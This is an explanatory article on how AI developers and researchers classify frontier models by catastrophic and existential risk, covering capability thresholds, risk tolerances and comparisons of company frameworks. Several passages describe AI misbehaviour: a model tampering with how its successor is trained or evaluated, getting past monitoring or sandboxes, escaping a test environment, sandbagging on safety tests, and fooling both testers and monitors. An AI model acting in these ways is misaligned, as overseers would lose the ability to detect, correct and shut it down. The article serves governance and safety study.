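# Classifying AI models by their potential for existential harm in the near term

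## What is being classified, and by which harm

Companies that build the most capable AI models sort them by level of danger and attach safeguards to each level. A model at a low level is sold with ordinary protections. A model at a high level may need tighter security around its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy), filters on its answers, access limited to a few approved customers or, at the top of some scales, a halt to its development. Regulators have begun to sort models too, often by the amount of computation used to train them. Much of this work aims to prevent catastrophe. The most extreme catastrophe is existential harm, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its own future.

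On 7 August 2026, for example, after a few days of testing an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level on its scale. As a result, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI kept many Astra-related research jobs on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard.

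OpenAI's finding concerned what Astra might be able to do to computer systems. It did not include a probability that Astra would help to end humanity, and no major developer's scheme includes one for any model. Developers instead grade proxies, which are abilities they treat as signs that a model could contribute to a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, describes the company's pre-release tests as measuring "proxies that approximate" whether a model has reached a new tier of risk.

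### Where the practice came from

The pattern comes from biology, where laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels, with stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, borrowed the idea for its first Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, and called its tiers AI Safety Levels. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the older versions of the policy matched each level of capability with the safeguards that Anthropic thought necessary to keep the risk acceptable. The general proposal for such policies came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind and to name the thresholds at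 which they would judge a risk intolerable.

Containment levels borrowed from microbiology are harder to apply to AI models. A microbiologist choosing a level usually knows the organism, because it has infected people before and doctors have recorded the deaths. A new model has no such record, so its developer has to find out what it can do and then argue that those abilities could lead to a harm that has never happened.

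### From an ability to a risk

Anthropic sells two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, that run on the same underlying model. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic gave Fable strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and made it available to everyone. Organisations have to apply for Mythos, which gives more access to work such as finding software vulnerabilities.

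The *model* here is the trained network. A *system* is the model together with its tools, instructions, permissions and safeguards. Fable and Mythos are two systems built on one model, so they share everything the network has learned but differ in how much of it outside users can access. Additions to a model can also make the system more capable than the model appeared in testing. OpenAI treats a one-time measurement of a model as a lower bound on its abilities, partly because better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) can bring out more. For some dangers, OpenAI thinks it is more useful to examine the system than the model. For example, it expects monitoring after release to do more against political influence campaigns than any test of the model beforehand.

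A capability is not yet a risk. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, takes his vocabulary from safety engineering, where a *hazard* is a potential source of harm. He treats a model's capabilities as hazards because they are dual-use: the same command of biology can serve a medical laboratory or a weapons maker. His chain for weapons has three links. The hazard is a model with weapons-relevant abilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. *Risk* brings in how likely the chain is to run to its end. In its simplest form,

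expected harm = likelihood × severity.

The formula gives odd results for existential harm. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, the same as an accident that is certain to kill 8,000. Few people who worry about extinction would call those equal, because humanity can recover from such an accident but not from extinction. The result is also unreliable, because no test of a model comes close to measuring a probability that small, and an error of a factor of 100 would change the expected toll to 80 or 800,000 deaths.

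Likelihood is assessed only at the second stage, so a model can cross a capability threshold while the risk stays low. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July 2026 were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

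When developers do judge likelihood, they mostly use words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) as "low", and calls severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice "very unlikely". OpenAI writes that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattack, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its published tiers describe models' abilities.

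Published estimates of catastrophic risk concern AI as a whole. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 25%, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. That figure cannot be divided among Claude models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that whether someone can use a model to build a weapon depends on the safeguards around it, and that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back. This is a good argument against assigning a model a single probability, but a much weaker one against giving a probability for a model released in a stated way with stated safeguards. Developers do not publish that kind of estimate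 for extinction either.

### How bad is bad enough

Every framework must define how large a harm must be before it counts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, not a statutory one, to mean the gravest harms that advanced AI could do, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework.

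OpenAI also uses a much lower threshold for harm in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which it published in May to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The risks in scope include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident.

| Where the definition stands | Deaths | Money | Existential harm in the definition? |
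|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, legal-compliance framework | more than 50, in one incident | $1 billion, in one incident | no |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | thousands, counting grave injuries | hundreds of billions of dollars | no |
| Chin, research definition of catastrophic risk | several million, or severe disruption of the global order | no figure | yes, as a subset |
| Anthropic, scaling policy | no figure | no figure | yes, by name |

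Several thousand deaths is roughly a hundred times as many as 50, and the financial damage rises by at least the same factor. The death of everyone alive would be more than a million times as many deaths again. Of the three company definitions, only Anthropic's mentions existential harm.

OpenAI's stated purpose in setting a high bar for severe harm is to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size. A low threshold has advantages too, because harms near it are common enough to study and concrete enough to write into a statute, and a developer who watches for them will catch a dangerous model sooner than one who waits for signs of extinction. But it also groups very different events together. An AI-assisted cyberattack that costs $1 billion would be a disaster for its victims but would have no bearing on whether humanity survives. Anthropic's definition avoids that confusion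 but is less precise, because two careful people could disagree about whether an outcome amounts to "fundamental destabilization", and the policy gives no number to settle it.

The harms behind particular thresholds are often much larger than the floor. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic has in mind events at least comparable to COVID-19 in their consequences. OpenAI ties its top biological level to millions of deaths, though a few million people are less than a thousandth of humanity. Permanence, the other mark of existential harm, enters OpenAI's scheme only indirectly, through one of the five conditions a danger must meet before OpenAI tracks it most closely. That condition requires the harm to be immediate or impossible to feasibly remedy, so an irreversible harm to thousands of people would meet it.

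### How one model could contribute

Weapons are the most direct route, because a model could supply the skill that a person or group lacks to kill on a large scale. Anthropic worries more about well-funded teams using a model to design something new, which today would require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The step from mass killing to extinction is the least certain. To threaten the species, a pathogen would have to reach nearly everyone, or kill so many that the survivors could never rebuild. Neither company's weapons thresholds require a threat on that scale. A model that crosses one has shown that it could help cause a terrible pandemic, but whether such a pandemic could lead to extinction is still debated.

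Loss of control does not require a malicious human. OpenAI describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For legal purposes, OpenAI also includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This definition too covers far more than existential harm, since theft by a software agent is far less severe than the end of human self-government.

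Anthropic describes a narrower path that comes closer to existential harm. An AI company relies heavily on a model in its own work and gives it wide access. The model could then tamper with how the company trains the next model, or with the evidence staff use to judge whether the next model is safe. This would cause no immediate catastrophe, but would result in what Anthropic calls "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". A model too weak to cause a catastrophe itself could therefore make one more likely through its successors, even before the company released it to anyone.

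Skill at hacking increases the risk by both routes. OpenAI warns that attacks on military or industrial systems could themselves be catastrophic, and that a model able to get past monitoring or sandboxing (sealed environments for risky tests) could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as The Free Press Journal reported. The breach is evidence that models can escape the environments developers mean to keep them in, but not that anyone lost the power to switch the model off.

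Developers include automated AI research on the list because it could accelerate the other dangers, though faster research does not itself kill anyone. Anthropic argues that AI research alone could speed up progress until all the other threats "develop very quickly". OpenAI adds that new abilities could then appear faster than its oversight, including human control of the AI, can find and contain them. A model that does this work well might be harmless in every other respect and still lead to a dangerous model a year sooner.

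These routes suit a scheme that grades one model at a time, since each begins with something a particular model can do, but other routes fit it poorly. Chin distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control, and notes that developers' capability assessments are typically based on the sudden kind, along with weapons and cyberattack. He also points to harms that arise from interactions among many AI agents and that nobody can trace to a single agent. Grading each agent separately could miss these harms entirely.

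### What short timelines add

A classification of today's model alone is less useful to someone who expects dangerous abilities within months or a few years, because they also need to know what its successor could do a few months from now.

The pace at Anthropic shows how quickly a judgement about a model can go out of date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Three unreleased models finished training between July and October, so a judgement about the July model was two models out of date by autumn.

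Anthropic has since classified its own trajectory. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the company's stock-market filing. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, basing this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Mythos 5.2 (the safety document released with the model), dated a day earlier, it judged with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because only the second is about a single model.

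Zinner's reason for judging ahead of the evidence is that the research behind faster progress is already over by the time benchmark scores show it. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. The filing leaves out which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects and when. METR, which saw far more than the public, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them because the details are commercially sensitive and because publishing what drives the speedup could show other developers how to go faster.

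## Deriving a threshold from a harm

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, and a developer sets one to prevent a harm. To derive the threshold, the developer has to choose which harms to track, describe how a model could cause each one, decide how much added risk is tolerable, and work out how capable a model would have to be to exceed that tolerance. Most companies publish little about the risk they would tolerate, and without a defined tolerance the choice of threshold is largely a matter of judgement.

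### Choosing which harms to track

OpenAI has published an explicit rule for choosing. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an ability becomes a Tracked Category, which OpenAI tests before each major release, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
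- **Severe:** at least one plausible threat model ends in severe harm, as the framework defines it.
- **Net new:** without frontier AI, and with tools such as those available in 2021, nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right.

Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI is still working on threat models and tests for five others, which it lists as Research Categories: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a safety test), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities.

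Requiring a risk to be measurable can exclude grave risks that are hard to test for. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons off the main list partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, though it also pointed to physical obstacles such as obtaining fissile material. It left autonomous replication off because the threat models were not yet mature enough. OpenAI did not base either decision on a finding that the harm would be small. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi argues that defending only against dangers someone can describe in detail is bound to fail, especially for models that can copy themselves and act on their own.

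His strongest complaint is about persuasion. The first version of the framework tracked it, with a top level for a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. The 2025 version dropped persuasion from both lists. OpenAI explained that these risks do not fit its criteria for severe harms and that many of them need society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what the company does about them instead: rules for how its models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

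OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion had failed. thezvi could find only one technical explanation, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He grants that the requirement makes some sense, because a harm needs less preparation if people can deal with it after it starts. But someone a model has persuaded may not want to undo the effect, and may persuade others to leave it alone too. This is a good objection to the fifth criterion, which depends on people noticing the harm and wanting to repair it.

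Persuasion is therefore a weaker example of the measurability problem than nuclear weapons, though the difficulty of measuring it may still have played a part. In its May 2026 document on legal compliance, OpenAI listed harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but gave it no tiers, and wrote that it was still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk.

A threshold that nobody can test will never trigger anything, so the criterion is a fair reason not to set one for persuasion. But it doesn't justify failing to watch persuasion at all, because the second list exists for abilities that need more work before anyone can measure them.

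A list of named risks also leaves out the ones nobody has thought of. OpenAI's first framework committed the company to a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk and treated unknown dangers as a separate category. OpenAI dropped both from the second version. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the published frameworks of twelve companies and found that nine had no commitment to look for unknown risks.

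### From a threat model to a tolerance

OpenAI's tests for biological weapons follow five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Listing the stages shows where a model's help would matter. If would-be attackers nearly always fail at one stage, a model that helps only with the others adds little risk, however good its answers are. Chin distinguishes this kind of *threat modelling* from the broader *risk modelling* because "threat" implies an attacker, and some AI risks do not have one.

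Ideally the model would include every path to the harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider this extremely difficult for a technology with so many uses, and suggest that developers begin with a few key scenarios. The resulting estimate will be too low by an unknown amount, because it leaves out every path the developer did not think of.

The developer then has to decide how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues call this limit a *risk threshold* and define it by the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per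 plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. When a risk falls between two such limits, operators typically have to keep reducing it until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the yearly likelihood they accept ranges from one in a million, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, in Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations. An AI regulator borrowing a threshold from another industry would have to choose among numbers that differ by a factor of up to 100,000. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators do borrow thresholds, but suspect that AI may need a proper weighing of costs and benefits instead, since its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry.

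The tolerance also depends on which risks count towards it. For a danger that already exists, such as terrorism, Koessler and colleagues would count only the marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds. They would measure it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. The marginal risk depends on the baseline. If each company measures its model against the models it expects competitors to release, each can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

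Another choice is the period over which to count harm. Twelve months suits a company's business calendar, but it would exclude harm from any weapon that takes several years to develop.

Tolerances for separate risks also add up. US rocket launch regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, but later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. An AI company that wrote ten threat models and gave each the same tolerance would accept ten times that risk in total, and other companies would add their own.

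### A worked example

Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most 0.01 catastrophes a year, or one a century. The threat model assumes that 20 people a year want to carry out a mass attack, and that each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model. All numbers in this example are invented.

Without the model, the expected number of catastrophes is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year. The tolerance allows this to rise to 0.03. If the model helps all 20 attackers equally, it can multiply their chance of success by up to 0.03 ÷ 0.02 = 1.5. In general,

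largest allowed factor = 1 + tolerance ÷ (number of attackers × unaided chance of success).

The answer changes a great deal with the number of attackers:

| Attackers a year | Expected catastrophes a year without the model | Most the tolerance allows | Largest allowed factor | Each attacker's chance at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 0.15% |
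| 200 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 1.05 | 0.105% |

The same model could be well within the limit in the first row and far over it in the third. For example, a model that triples an attacker's chance of success is acceptable if there are two attackers but unacceptable if there are 20. AI companies are badly placed to know which number is right. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments have the intelligence about malicious groups, while companies know what models can do.

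Mistakes about the unaided chance of success have the same effect. If that chance were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the allowed factor for 20 attackers would be 6. The model might also lead more people to try. Ten extra attackers with the same 0.1% chance would use up the whole tolerance, even if the model gave nobody any real help.

The choice of tolerance matters just as much. If a catastrophe means 1,000 deaths, a tolerance of 0.01 a year is 10,000 times as lax as the British figure of one in a million. With 20 attackers, the British figure would allow the model to multiply each attacker's chances by only 1.00005, which is practically no help. A company held to that standard would have to rely almost entirely on safeguards. If safeguards deny the model's help to 18 of the 20 attackers, the model could multiply the chances of the other two by six and still meet the tolerance of 0.01 a year.

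Even with perfect inputs, nobody could test for the factor directly. An experiment with conventional error rates would need nearly 80,000 people in each group, all attempting the attack, to tell a success rate of 0.15% from one of 0.1%. The developer has to test something else, such as whether a novice with the model's help can complete a particular laboratory task, and then judge how much success at that task would raise the chance of a real attack.

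A cautious developer could plan for 200 attackers and set the threshold at a factor of 1.05. If there are actually only two, the permitted increase is a hundredth of what it could have been, and the developer will restrict many models that pose little danger. If the developer plans for two attackers and there are actually 200, a model at the threshold adds one catastrophe a year instead of one a century. The second mistake is much worse, which is a reason to lean towards caution, but this calculation doesn't determine how cautious to be.

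### How much weight the estimate can bear

Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should help companies set capability thresholds but should not be the only basis for them. They recommend that companies first define the risk they will tolerate, then use threat models to identify the abilities that would make a model exceed it, and then decide about particular models mainly by testing for those abilities. They reason that society ultimately cares about risk, but estimates of it are unreliable. Abilities are an imperfect proxy for risk, but testers can measure them with much less uncertainty.

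Setting a tolerance first helps even if the numbers behind it are rough. It gives different dangers a common unit, such as expected deaths. Without one, a company could set its biological threshold at a far more dangerous level than its cyber threshold without noticing. It also commits the company before the results come in, when it is less tempted to decide that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. Finally, it makes the company consider how likely a harm is. Koessler and colleagues thought that companies were mostly asking whether an ability could cause great harm, which can make thresholds too strict when other obstacles would prevent the harm.

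The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risk well. There are few past incidents to learn from, the worst events are rare, and people have a poor understanding of how the models work. Koessler and colleagues accept this, so they want the estimates to inform decisions but not dictate them. They also warn that a company that must stay under a risk limit has a motive to produce low estimates. They suggest using outside assessors and having each one judge only one stage of an attack, so that nobody can manipulate the total estimate. That would make this harder, though the company could still choose the stages.

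Their compromise also leaves companies a good deal of freedom. A company might find that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and keep it anyway, because the capability is very beneficial or because it distrusts the risk estimate. Distrust is reasonable when the estimate is poor, but AI risk estimates are nearly always poor, so a company could nearly always use this as an excuse. Koessler and colleagues also suggest a stronger version, which would require a company that exceeds a risk threshold to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release.

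*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, relies more on numbers where the data allow it. It followed a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, and describes three ways to define a tier.

*Quantitative tiers* are based on the chance of a given amount of harm. In the memo's illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Caputo and colleagues recommend this method for risks like those other industries already manage, and consider cybersecurity the best candidate. Cyberattacks were common before AI, which provides a baseline. Analysts can also correct their estimates as they go, because organisations already report many attacks and AI will probably help with small attacks on weak systems before large attacks on strong ones.

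*Scenario-based tiers* are for risks that nobody can quantify. Experts choose representative disasters and describe how each would unfold. The complete disaster defines the top tier, and partial versions of it define the lower ones.

*Capability-based tiers* depend on what the model can do. Caputo and colleagues recommend them only where it is impossible to develop even scenarios, because an ability shows little about how likely or severe the harm would be. But AI companies mostly use these tiers, including for cyberattack.

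Caputo and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, so that a model that comes close to a tier counts as being in it. The buffer should be wider where measurement is poorer and where the tier is more dangerous. In the attacker example, this would favour a threshold nearer to 1.05 than to 6.

### Why loss of control resists the arithmetic

The attacker example works because there are people to count. For loss of control, a developer would have to estimate how often a model would try to escape human control, how often it would succeed and how bad the result would be, and there is no good figure for any of these.

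Nobody has yet permanently lost control of an advanced AI system, although the breach of Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 showed that a model can get out of a test environment. This clean record is weak evidence of safety. If developers had released, say, 300 equally dangerous advanced models without such a disaster, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of disaster was below about 1% per model. A 1% chance is still very high for an event that could end human control of the future. The models are also not equally dangerous, since the next one will probably be more capable than any in the record.

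Severity is no easier to estimate. Caputo and colleagues attribute the difficulty for loss of control to the range of possible outcomes, which runs from a stolen sum of money to extinction. A one-in-10,000 chance of an event that kills somewhere between 1,000 people and everyone alive has an expected toll of between 0.1 and 800,000 deaths. If we also count the generations that would never be born, the upper figure has no obvious limit.

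One response is to leave severity out and estimate only the probability of losing control. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that AI companies calculate this probability, which he calls the *Compton constant*. The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project who considered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues could answer this from known physics by comparing the energy a burning atmosphere would produce with the energy it would lose. AI researchers have no comparable theory of when a trained network will resist its makers, so a company would have to base its estimate largely on expert opinion.

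*Probabilistic risk assessment* is a more systematic way to do that. Engineers developed it for systems such as nuclear reactors, and researchers have proposed adapting it to AI. Analysts break an accident into a chain of smaller events, estimate the probability of each event given the ones before it, and multiply the probabilities. For loss of control, the chain might be that a model acquires aims its developers did not intend, tests do not reveal them, the company gives the model wide access, monitoring does not detect what it does, and nobody can shut it down in time.

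Errors in such a chain also multiply, so if each of the five estimates could be wrong by a factor of 3, the result could be wrong by a factor of 243 in either direction. The events are also connected. Suppose tests and monitoring would each miss a misaligned model 10% of the time. If the two failures were independent, both would happen 1% of the time. But a model that can fool the testers can probably fool the monitors as well, so the true figure could be close to 10%. Analysts can allow for this only if they know how strong the connection is. The exercise is more useful for showing which safeguard everything else depends on than for producing a final probability.

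Companies treat their own work in this area as tentative. OpenAI describes its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind sets no explicit risk acceptance criteria for its misalignment levels because it considers those levels exploratory and only illustrative, according to its framework as quoted by Stelling and colleagues.

### What companies have written down

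Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI compared companies' frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. A company that wrote "we may" scored lower than one that wrote "we will". One researcher first assessed each criterion, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

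No company scored 25% or more on defining a risk tolerance. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%. Nearly all the others scored below 10%.

The scores are low because companies describe the harms they want to avoid but not the probability they would accept. Eight of the twelve scored at least 25% for describing a tolerance in words. Meta scored 75% on that criterion by naming the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as fraud on a scale that causes widespread economic damage. xAI gave figures (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure) but set no tolerance for loss of control. No company scored above 10% for combining severity with probability. Almost none explained how they had arrived at their tolerance or said whether they had consulted anyone outside the company.

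The attacker example requires both a severity and an acceptable probability. Every release carries some chance of a thousand deaths, so if a company says only that it will not accept a thousand deaths, readers cannot tell whether it would accept a chance of one in a hundred or one in a billion.

The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would get 75% for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, which includes tolerances. They suggest that AI companies can borrow good governance from other industries, while good methods for estimating AI risk may not exist yet.

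These percentages deserve some caution because Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had published, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. They also gave credit for commitments regardless of quality, so a company could score well with a threshold set far too high. The standard they scored against came from an earlier paper that three of them, Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, had helped write. All three also helped write the Oxford memo, so the memo and the scores are not independent evidence that companies should use numbers. The central finding depends much less on the scoring, since anyone can check the frameworks for a probability.

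Companies sometimes describe their practice more generously. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the third version of its framework, it said its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 10% for describing a risk tolerance in words, because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. OpenAI's compliance document of May 2026 is also newer than the framework they scored. In the newer document, OpenAI says it considers both the scale and the probability of harm when it decides whether to accept the risk left after safeguards, but it does not give a probability that it would refuse to accept.

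## The levels developers use

Developers use different scales to classify their models. Anthropic has four thresholds. OpenAI has two levels in each of three domains, plus a second set of tiers that it uses for legal purposes. Google DeepMind has a list of "critical capability levels". The three companies agree fairly closely about weapons but much less about loss of control, where the levels come nearest to existential harm and are also the least settled.

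### How the scales are built

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Of its four thresholds, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research and development. The thresholds are not ranked, so a model could cross the research threshold without crossing either of the weapons thresholds. Anthropic has also stopped assigning numbered AI Safety Levels to future abilities, because it found that fixing a list of controls in advance was too rigid. It still uses the term for safeguards already in place. A threshold now marks the point at which a developer should make a strong argument that a particular catastrophe will not happen.

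OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, has the levels High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. A Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a new route "with no ready precedent". The levels differ mainly in whether the route is new, so a High model could still help to kill a great many people by a known method. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company now needs an approach that extends beyond this framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the framework's levels to classify Astra.

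OpenAI's legal-compliance document of May 2026 has three tiers each for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control. For weapons and cyberattack, it largely reuses the company's existing wording. Tier 2 corresponds to High, Tier 3 to Critical, and Tier 1 covers models that fall short of both. The tiers apply to released OpenAI models that the law covers, and to unreleased models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. When it published the document, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

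Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. In that framework, a critical capability level is a point at which a model, without further safeguards, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Most domains have only one such level.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's lower weapons threshold and OpenAI's High level are nearly the same. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage and to deploy it. A model reaches OpenAI's level if it gives such people meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's wording does not mention deployment, so a model that could help a student produce an agent but not spread it might reach OpenAI's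 level but not Anthropic's.

OpenAI measures a model's help against what a person could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. For its higher weapons threshold, Anthropic compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the year means that small gains from successive models are counted together. If a company compared each model with last year's, each might add too little to reach the threshold, even if novices could do far more after five years than before.

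OpenAI's tiers depend on whether a novice would succeed with the model's help, so a dangerous-looking answer alone does not put a model in a high tier. OpenAI's examples for its lowest tier include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and troubleshooting of common failures. A model reaches Tier 2 when its help resembles direct contact with an expert, would be hard for a non-specialist to find in manuals or online, and lets the person fix what goes wrong.

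The higher weapons levels concern new agents. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for the world-class specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit, all the way from designing the agent through testing and formulation to spreading it. OpenAI's Critical level has two alternative conditions:

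- the model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new member of the American government's most serious class of biological agents, which combine high mortality with easy transmission; or
- with tools and equipment attached, the model can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

The second condition concerns autonomy more than lethality. A model that could make a well-understood pathogen by itself would be Critical, because anyone with the equipment could then make it. OpenAI's first condition is easier to meet than Anthropic's threshold in one respect, since the model need only help with developing the agent. A model that could help an expert invent a pathogen but could not help anyone disperse it would be Critical at OpenAI but below Anthropic's threshold.

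Google DeepMind has a single level here, which also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. This definition is closer to a measure of risk than the other developers' definitions, because expected harm depends on how many people would try to cause it as well as on what the model can do. Anthropic's thresholds leave out nuclear weapons. OpenAI's upper tiers mention only biology and chemistry, although their heading includes radiological and nuclear threats.

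### Cyberattack and manipulation

OpenAI's High level for cyberattack covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to running attacks at scale. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI worries that this would upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

A Critical model can either find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the first ability as finding unknown flaws, with the right tools and access, "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step".

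The forum critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High level sounds vague and that the threshold for Critical sounds extremely high. The critic worries that AI might make human hackers vastly more effective before it automates their work, so a dangerous model would not count as High. OpenAI's wording partly avoids this problem, because it lists automation as one way to remove a bottleneck and allows for others. But it does not say how much a bottleneck must shrink, so the objection about vagueness still holds. The objection to Critical now looks weaker, because OpenAI classified Astra as Critical less than seventeen months after publishing the level.

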